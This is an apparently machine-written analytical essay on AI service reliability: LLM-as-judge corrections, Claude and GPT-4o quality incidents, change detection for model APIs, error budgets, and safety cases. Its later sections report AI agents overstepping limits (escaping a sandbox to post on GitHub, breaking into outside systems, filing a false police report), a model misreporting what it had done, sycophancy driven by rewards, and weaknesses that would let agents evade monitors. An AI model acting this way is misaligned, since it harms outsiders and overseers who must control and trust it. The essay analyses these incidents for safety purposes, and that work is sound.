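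A test that finds no difference between two versions of a model also doesn't prove that they are equally good. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and describe the result as lossless. If the two versions each score 98% on different sets of 1,000 questions, their true accuracies could plausibly differ by 1.2 points, which would mean 12,000 more wrong answers a day from the worse version. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines whether published claims of losslessness have enough evidence, and calculates how many questions such a claim requires.

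### A second model as judge

A second language model can grade far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

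$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers, fails 90% of wrong ones, and passes 93% of a day's answers overall. The corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.93 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.83}{0.85} \approx 97.6\%$$

The raw score made the service look much worse than it was, because most of the answers the judge marked wrong were right. If the judge really passes 97% of right answers, the corrected figure drops to 0.83 ÷ 0.87, or 95.4%. A two-point mistake about the judge therefore nearly doubles the estimated error rate, from 2.4% to 4.6%.

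Engineers can measure the judge's sensitivity only by having people grade some of the same answers. With 1,800 right answers, they would know the sensitivity to within about one percentage point. The service's estimated error rate could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.5%, so they could not tell whether it had met a 98% target. Real calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured its judge's sensitivity on 70 examples as 87.1%, plus or minus about eight points. The study allowed for this uncertainty in its results. It also assumed that the judge would make mistakes at the same rates on a kind of comparison missing from those examples, and described this assumption as plausible but untested.

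Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise figure than having people grade the same number of answers. By their formula, if a service is 98% correct and the judge is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers, the judge must be right about 98.2% of the time, slightly more often than the service itself. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to give a more precise figure than human grading, though one did so on an easier benchmark.

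A judge is more useful for noticing a change. In the example, a fall from 98% to 97% correct would lower the judge's pass rate from 93.3% to 92.45%. Detecting this takes about 14,400 answers from before the change and another 14,400 from after it. That is nearly four times as many as human graders need, but the judge can grade them overnight. The comparison works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same condition for reusing one calibration on several models. If a new version writes more confidently, the judge might pass more of its wrong answers, which would raise the score.

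A judge can also fail because of how engineers connect it to the rest of the system. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers read the agent's test conversations and compared their findings with the results of the automatic check that decides whether a conversation has failed. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch, and none of 23 confirmed defects in a batch of 100 conversations.

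The judge had flagged many more problems than this. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the judge could score only three qualities, none of which fitted, and it put 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Those scores had no effect on the check anyway, because its programmers had set it to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. No correction formula helps here, because a check that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. The evidence comes from one product, but anyone running a judge can repeat the test by reading 100 conversations that it passed.

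### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how these indicators perform when a company depends on them. It describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse over several weeks without causing an outage.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

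The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a wrong setting on TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. The bug occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

The third had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list, and they installed a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the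 workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as which operations ran before it.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to small groups first. It says the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The first bug would have been hard to detect anyway with only 0.8% of requests affected. If Sonnet 4 was right 98% of the time, and one in ten of its right answers became wrong on the wrong server, accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.08 percentage points. To detect that drop, engineers would have had to grade about 510,000 answers from before the bug and as many from after. With 16% of requests affected, about 1,700 from each period would have been enough.

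User reports revealed the problem slowly. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. They deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September and finished rolling it out on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the bug began.

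The compiler fault closely resembles a system accident. Two faults and a workaround interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and a sensible repair set off the failure. Two unrelated bugs then made the symptoms harder to understand. But the failure did not fully meet Perrow's definition of a system accident, because the system was not tightly coupled. None of the bugs caused another, and engineers could have withdrawn each change at any point once they suspected it. They had weeks to act, but no measurement alerted them to the problem. The routing error was closer to a component failure accident, since sending requests to the wrong machines is a familiar mistake and a check on their destination would have caught it.

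### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
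| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first change deliberately traded some capability for speed, because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, but users disagreed about whether this was worth it. A bug in the second change made the program clear old reasoning on every turn after an idle hour instead of only once, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change passed several weeks of testing before release. Engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

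Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline in quality. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of saving money, while another wondered whether very long inputs were to blame. Anthropic could not easily confirm or dismiss such complaints, because users often make them. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that in 2023 users accused OpenAI of weakening GPT-4, which OpenAI denied.

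After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic had promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but its tests did not reproduce these problems at first. One reason may be that all three faults lay in the software around the model and the API, neither of which had changed. Two unrelated experiments also hid the clearing bug from many of Anthropic's own staff. A correctness indicator therefore has to measure the product that customers use, including its settings and instructions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

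### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the third case, the indicators moved in the wrong direction. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions.

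OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

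Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group using the new version with users of the old one, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to support them, and it released the model because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see that the model was behaving badly. They changed its instructions that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

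Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem. The A/B test was in effect a canary release, and it failed because its measure had the same flaw as the training. If flattery earns clicks, a model trained partly on clicks will both flatter more and do better in a test that counts clicks. A larger test group would have made the result more precise without correcting this flaw. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process, and says that it will block a release over such concerns even when its other measurements look good. This gives human judgement more weight, but judgement is harder to apply consistently than a numerical threshold.

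### Detecting a changed model from outside

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know that the provider has changed anything. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes fails to follow the instruction. No error appears, and the company learns of the problem weeks later from dissatisfied customers.

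Customers can detect changes to a model by rerunning a benchmark every hour, but this is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The customer sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model alters these probabilities slightly. They also vary a little between requests to an unchanged model, so a statistical test compares their averages over many requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 using a set of 100 algebra questions.

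Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no independent record of when models changed, so some of these may be false alarms. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned these probabilities. They therefore developed a method that needs only the answers. It looks for short prompts for which a model gives two possible first tokens almost exactly equal probability. With randomness set as low as possible, the model normally returns the same first token every time, but on these prompts either token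 can appear. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

Each check sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same one all three times a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would repeat itself on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public record confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

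If a model's weights are public, customers can also run their own copy and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this that avoids unusual patterns of requests, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognize the test and switch to the genuine model.

These methods detect whether a model has changed, not whether it has got worse. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measured how far hosted models had departed from a reference and found little connection with their accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, though large departures did coincide with more failures on long tasks. The methods would also struggle to detect a bug like Anthropic's routing error in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a customer who sends one test request an hour would reach it about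 once every five days, and the result would look like noise.

### What a budget for wrong answers leaves out

An objective for correctness is most useful where code can check the answers, as with a service that copies figures from invoices. Engineers can then count failures almost as they count error codes, though even a perfect count would leave out some of what matters. For a general chatbot, they can set an objective only for a graded sample of answers and treat a fall in the score as a reason to investigate.

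A count of wrong answers ignores severity, just as a count of failed requests does. In one of the coffee agent's test conversations, a customer says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, then tells the agent to confirm her order anyway. If the agent sends her a milky coffee without a warning, that uses up no more of the error budget than misquoting a coffee's caffeine content. Engineers can set a separate, much stricter target for dangerous answers, but they may not be able to measure it. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, which is ten a day at this service. A random sample of 3,800 answers has less than a 4% chance of including even one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, people would have to grade about 300,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. They can find more dangerous conversations by searching for them deliberately, but that doesn't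 give the rate.

The budget also treats wrong answers as if they were scattered at random. If 2% of a day's million questions are about the dose of one medicine, and the model gets that dose wrong every time but answers everything else correctly, the service still scores 98%. All 20,000 people who ask get the same wrong dose, and asking again doesn't help them. Doctors make mistakes too, but 20,000 patients who ask different doctors are unlikely to all get the same wrong answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company released the update that made the model too flattering, so one change in the model's behavior could reach a very large number of them within days.

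Finally, people disagree about what a correct answer is. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or have some rule for settling their differences. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for advice about a divorce or a summary of a political dispute. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o update that no single default could suit everyone's preferences. If two careful reviewers disagree about 5% of a service's answers, that exceeds the 2% budget, and whether the company meets its objective can depend on whose judgement it chooses to count.

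## Can cloud-served AI live with accidents instead of preventing them?

An error budget doesn't account for how severe a failure is, and this omission matters more when a model can act on other people's computers or help somebody plan an attack. Whether operators can tolerate such failures depends on how many of the conditions that let web services tolerate failures still hold.

### When has tolerating failure worked?

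Web companies could live with failures for five reasons. Failures were frequent and small enough to learn from, so Google could tally thousands of postmortems and Netflix could break a feature for 1% of its users. Engineers usually noticed a failure quickly. They could put the service back as it was. Boundaries, such as those around a cell or a zone, limited the damage. And the people affected could accept the loss, as viewers do when they press play again, or the company could compensate them.

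Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Staff don't need to notice a soft-deleted file the same day if they can restore it for 30 days. A limit on the size of failures is harder to replace, because one large enough failure can outweigh everything engineers learned from small ones.

| Failure | Frequent and small enough to learn from? | Noticed quickly? | Reversible? | Limited in size? | Who bears it? |
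|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | Yes | Within minutes | The outage is, but a cancelled operation isn't | Yes, though one outage can reach every customer | Mostly customers, who may get refunds |
| Worse answers | Usually | Sometimes only after weeks | The model is, but decisions people made on its advice aren't | Only by how many people act on the answers | Users and anyone their decisions affect |
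| Leaked data | Rarely | Often late | No | By how much data the service holds | The people the data describes |
| Harmful act by an agent | Near misses are, but the worst acts aren't | If somebody monitors the agent | Depends on the act | By the agent's permissions, if they hold | Often strangers |
| Help with mass harm | No | Perhaps only after the attack | No | No known limit | Strangers, who never agreed to the risk |

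Outages meet the conditions for an error budget well enough, except where a hospital or police force has no fallback. A drop in answer quality is harder to tolerate, mainly because engineers can't easily measure whether answers are correct.

Nobody can reverse a leak, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss put privacy breaches among the losses with an error budget of zero.

Harmful acts by agents vary the most in severity. An agent that can only edit a draft can do little damage, while the same model with access to a company's bank account could ruin the company. The operator therefore decides how tolerable an agent's mistakes are when setting its permissions.

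Help with mass harm, such as advice that lets somebody make a biological weapon, meets none of the conditions. A provider can't tolerate all of its safeguards failing in an attack, but it can tolerate one failing in a test and learn from it. If testers get a model to answer a question it should have refused, engineers can fix the filter before anyone misuses the answer.

Compensation is limited too, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and the public would bear the rest. Victims would also have to show who was at fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability easily. They propose safety documentation that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

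### One failure in a million

Suppose that a service fails 1,000 times a day. Nearly all of the failures cost $1 each, but one in a million costs $1 billion. The average failure then costs at least

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$1{,}000$$

and the ordinary failures add another dollar. An error budget counts the billion-dollar event as one error.

A team that works from the error budget will focus on the wrong failures. Halving the ordinary failures prevents 500,000 of every million errors and saves $500,000. Lowering the chance of the huge failure by 1% saves $10 million on average but makes no visible difference to the error count.

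The team probably won't discover the mistake from its records soon. At 1,000 failures a day, the huge failure happens about once every 2.7 years, so the team has a 69% chance of not seeing one in any given year. In a year without one, the records will show an average cost of $1 per failure.

Engineers could weight each failure by its cost. This works for losses they have seen before, such as the value of an abandoned order. For a loss that has never happened, they would have to guess both its cost and its probability. If one failure in 100,000 causes a $1 billion loss, the average failure costs $10,000. If only one in ten million does, the average is about $100.

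Capping the possible loss removes most of the need to guess about rare events. If the account an agent can spend from never holds more than $1 million, a one-in-a-million event that empties it adds at most $1 to the average loss. Knight Capital's $2 million limit could have capped its loss this way if a program had enforced it. Nobody can cap the harm this way once somebody has instructions for making a pathogen.

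### The case for learning from use

OpenAI uses what it calls iterative deployment: it gives a new system to a limited group, watches for problems, and fixes them before giving more people access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains some of the best evidence for this approach.

Some of OpenAI's staff had been using a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Once, it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

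OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the sequence isn't. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity and restored limited access.

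OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, a developer that waits for complete tests will never release its model. Running a small trial before a wide release lets the developer find faults while they do less harm.

The account also shows the limits of a small trial. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but others had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it. Nobody minded, because the post described a faster way to train a small model. If it had contained a customer's data, withdrawing it would not have undone the exposure.

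One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. It failed only because it timed out, so a rating based on the outcome is a poor guide to how much damage the next such command could do. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is a short record. If serious incidents happened once every four weeks on average, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in a given four weeks.

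Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly for tolerating accidents in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly, especially those that handle dangerous things. An operator would trust a system with an important job only after it had done smaller ones reliably, so serious faults should appear while little is at stake.

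Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic measures. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm, whatever its source. Much of this work takes place outside the model. A model that writes an email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the recipient's mail filter can use other evidence. They add that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems.

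### When there is no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for a disaster that ends human history. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Survivors of an ordinary disaster can change the law or the design, but extinction leaves nobody to do so, which means people have to act before they have seen an example. A long record of survival is also weak reassurance, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

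The argument is sound for any risk that fits the definition, but it doesn't show that AI is such a risk. It also leaves open whether people could learn enough from smaller accidents to prevent the fatal one, as the nuclear industry could have learned from Davis-Besse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, tried to close that gap in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepts that researchers can experiment freely on weak systems, but argues that at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone, and their methods for controlling it will have to work on that first critical attempt. He considers good behaviour by weaker systems poor evidence that the methods will work, because a model that can't escape behaves the same whether or not it would escape once it could.

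Reliability engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. Amazon's fallback for its cache had never run under real conditions, and it failed when it did. Engineers would normally respond with a canary release, which gives a change to a small share of users first. But if a system can copy itself elsewhere, releasing it to 1% of users doesn't limit the harm to those users.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that there may be no single critical attempt. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a model not quite able to cause a catastrophe should try and fail, and its developer would see the attempt. Yudkowsky would answer that a capable model may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. OpenAI takes that possibility seriously enough to recommend that developers track how often models realize they are being tested, according to *How OpenAI plans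 to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts. In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI wrote that it had come to see advanced AI as a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi called the statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. If capabilities increase suddenly, or if models conceal their faults, OpenAI's method could fail even if its engineers carry it out perfectly.

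Recent incidents provide some evidence on whether small failures warn of large ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says the company had already described both problems in its reports on earlier models. These warnings support the case for tolerance, but they didn't prevent the incidents, the same weakness the Davis-Besse memo exposed.

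Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that delaying AI by a year lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, but also postponed medical advances that would have saved 500,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk of extinction would save 800,000 lives on average, so someone who counts only people now alive would favour the delay. They would oppose it if the reduction were one in 100,000, which would save only 80,000 lives. Someone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom does, could favour the delay in both cases.

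People also disagree about consent. A patient may accept a risky new drug because she gets the benefit, but people harmed by someone else's AI agent may gain nothing from it. Narayanan and Kapoor give weight to the freedom and competition that strict preventive controls would take away, and those losses would also fall partly on people who had no say.

### What developers did in 2026

During 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other people's computer systems, including government websites and the systems of Hugging Face, an AI-hosting company. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of Anthropic's agents had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to UA.News'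 *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

None of those organizations had agreed to take part in a trial. Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when failures affect only the developer and its willing users, but these failures affected outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect systems to earn trust in small jobs first, but these agents reached the organizations' computers before the owners had decided to trust the agents with anything. The reported harm was limited, however, and both developers changed how they work.

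In August, OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs that involved its Astra models until it could move them to more secure systems. It had mainly monitored its own staff's use of models and its largest training runs, which it had considered the riskiest. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first model that OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

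OpenAI, the leading defender of learning from use, does not rely on it for every failure. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the "High" level, and during development at the higher "Critical" level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company prepares in advance for risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning too sudden to notice in time or impossible to reverse.

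Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. A Russian report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), describes a new program that detects suspicious actions as they happen, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. In October, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal tests of agents until it is confident that it can control and track what they do.

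OpenAI's longest reported halt followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident but stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Teams similarly stop releasing software when they exhaust their error budget, but OpenAI stopped after a single contained failure.

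During the halt, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, a form of chaos engineering. They found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Tandem had similarly traced outages in the 1980s to fixes that had not been installed.

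OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

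In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the training halt had not affected. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. Supporters of iterative development can say that the tests worked, but their critics can point out that a newer model was less trustworthy than the one before, so safety doesn't automatically improve with ability.

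### From error budgets to safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

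When nobody knows whether a system is safe, an error budget lets developers proceed until failures show that they should stop, while a safety case requires them to wait until they can show that it is safe.

Some of OpenAI's guidelines would be familiar to a reliability engineer, such as using a live monitor that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a training run. Others apply only to AI. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, and they should keep its written reasoning from the programs that grade it, because the model might learn to disguise that reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's later use. OpenAI also concedes that AI safety cases can't yet match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power.

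Part of the difficulty is in combining safeguards. Suppose a model escapes its restricted environment in one training run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one forbidden action in 100 during tests. A safety case might multiply these and conclude that an unnoticed escape happens once in 100,000 runs. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. If a model skilled enough to escape can also evade the monitor half the time, the figure is

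$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

which is fifty times as often. The weakness that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring is a good reason to doubt independence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and accepts that they slow its releases. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company has also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. That makes repair fast, but somebody still has to notice the problem and give the command.

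Outside pressure has also grown. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then named four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They will see evidence that outsiders lacked, which should make it harder to write a safety case in the company's favour.

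Pausing voluntarily also puts a developer at a disadvantage while competitors carry on. On 1 December, reports described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman for standards that would apply to every developer. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new level of capability, and that the industry would limit how far AI may surpass people. The proposal measures capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

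Perplexity is a weak basis for a safety limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the company's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

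### One model for everyone

Serving a model from the cloud gives its provider two advantages over publishing the weights. It can withdraw the model from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It can also see patterns that no single customer could.

Suppose 10,000 companies each run 100 agents on the same model, and each agent does ten tasks a day. A new version does something harmful in one task in 10,000. Each company sees one such act every ten days on average and may dismiss it as a fluke. Across all the companies there are 1,000 a day, or about 40 in the first hour. A provider that monitors for them could withdraw the version the same day, while separate companies might take weeks to realize they had the same problem. The provider can do this only if customers let it monitor their agents, and a bank or hospital may refuse.

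The same arrangement spreads every fault to every customer, as in the example of the hospitals that shared one email provider. If the companies split evenly among ten unrelated models, a fault in one model would reach only 1,000 of them. A gradual release would not reveal a fault that appears only on a particular later date, such as the deadline for a new tax form, and with one model that fault could affect a million agents on the same morning.

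Withdrawing a model doesn't stop someone from running a stolen copy. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, and the problems behind Anthropic's incidents had also appeared in earlier models.

The more customers rely on a model, the harder it becomes to switch off. If hospitals use it to sort urgent referrals, withdrawing it without notice would cause some of the same harm as November's Microsoft outage. A provider that expects to switch a model off could rehearse doing so, as Google did with Chubby, by withdrawing it for short, announced periods to find out which customers can't manage without it.
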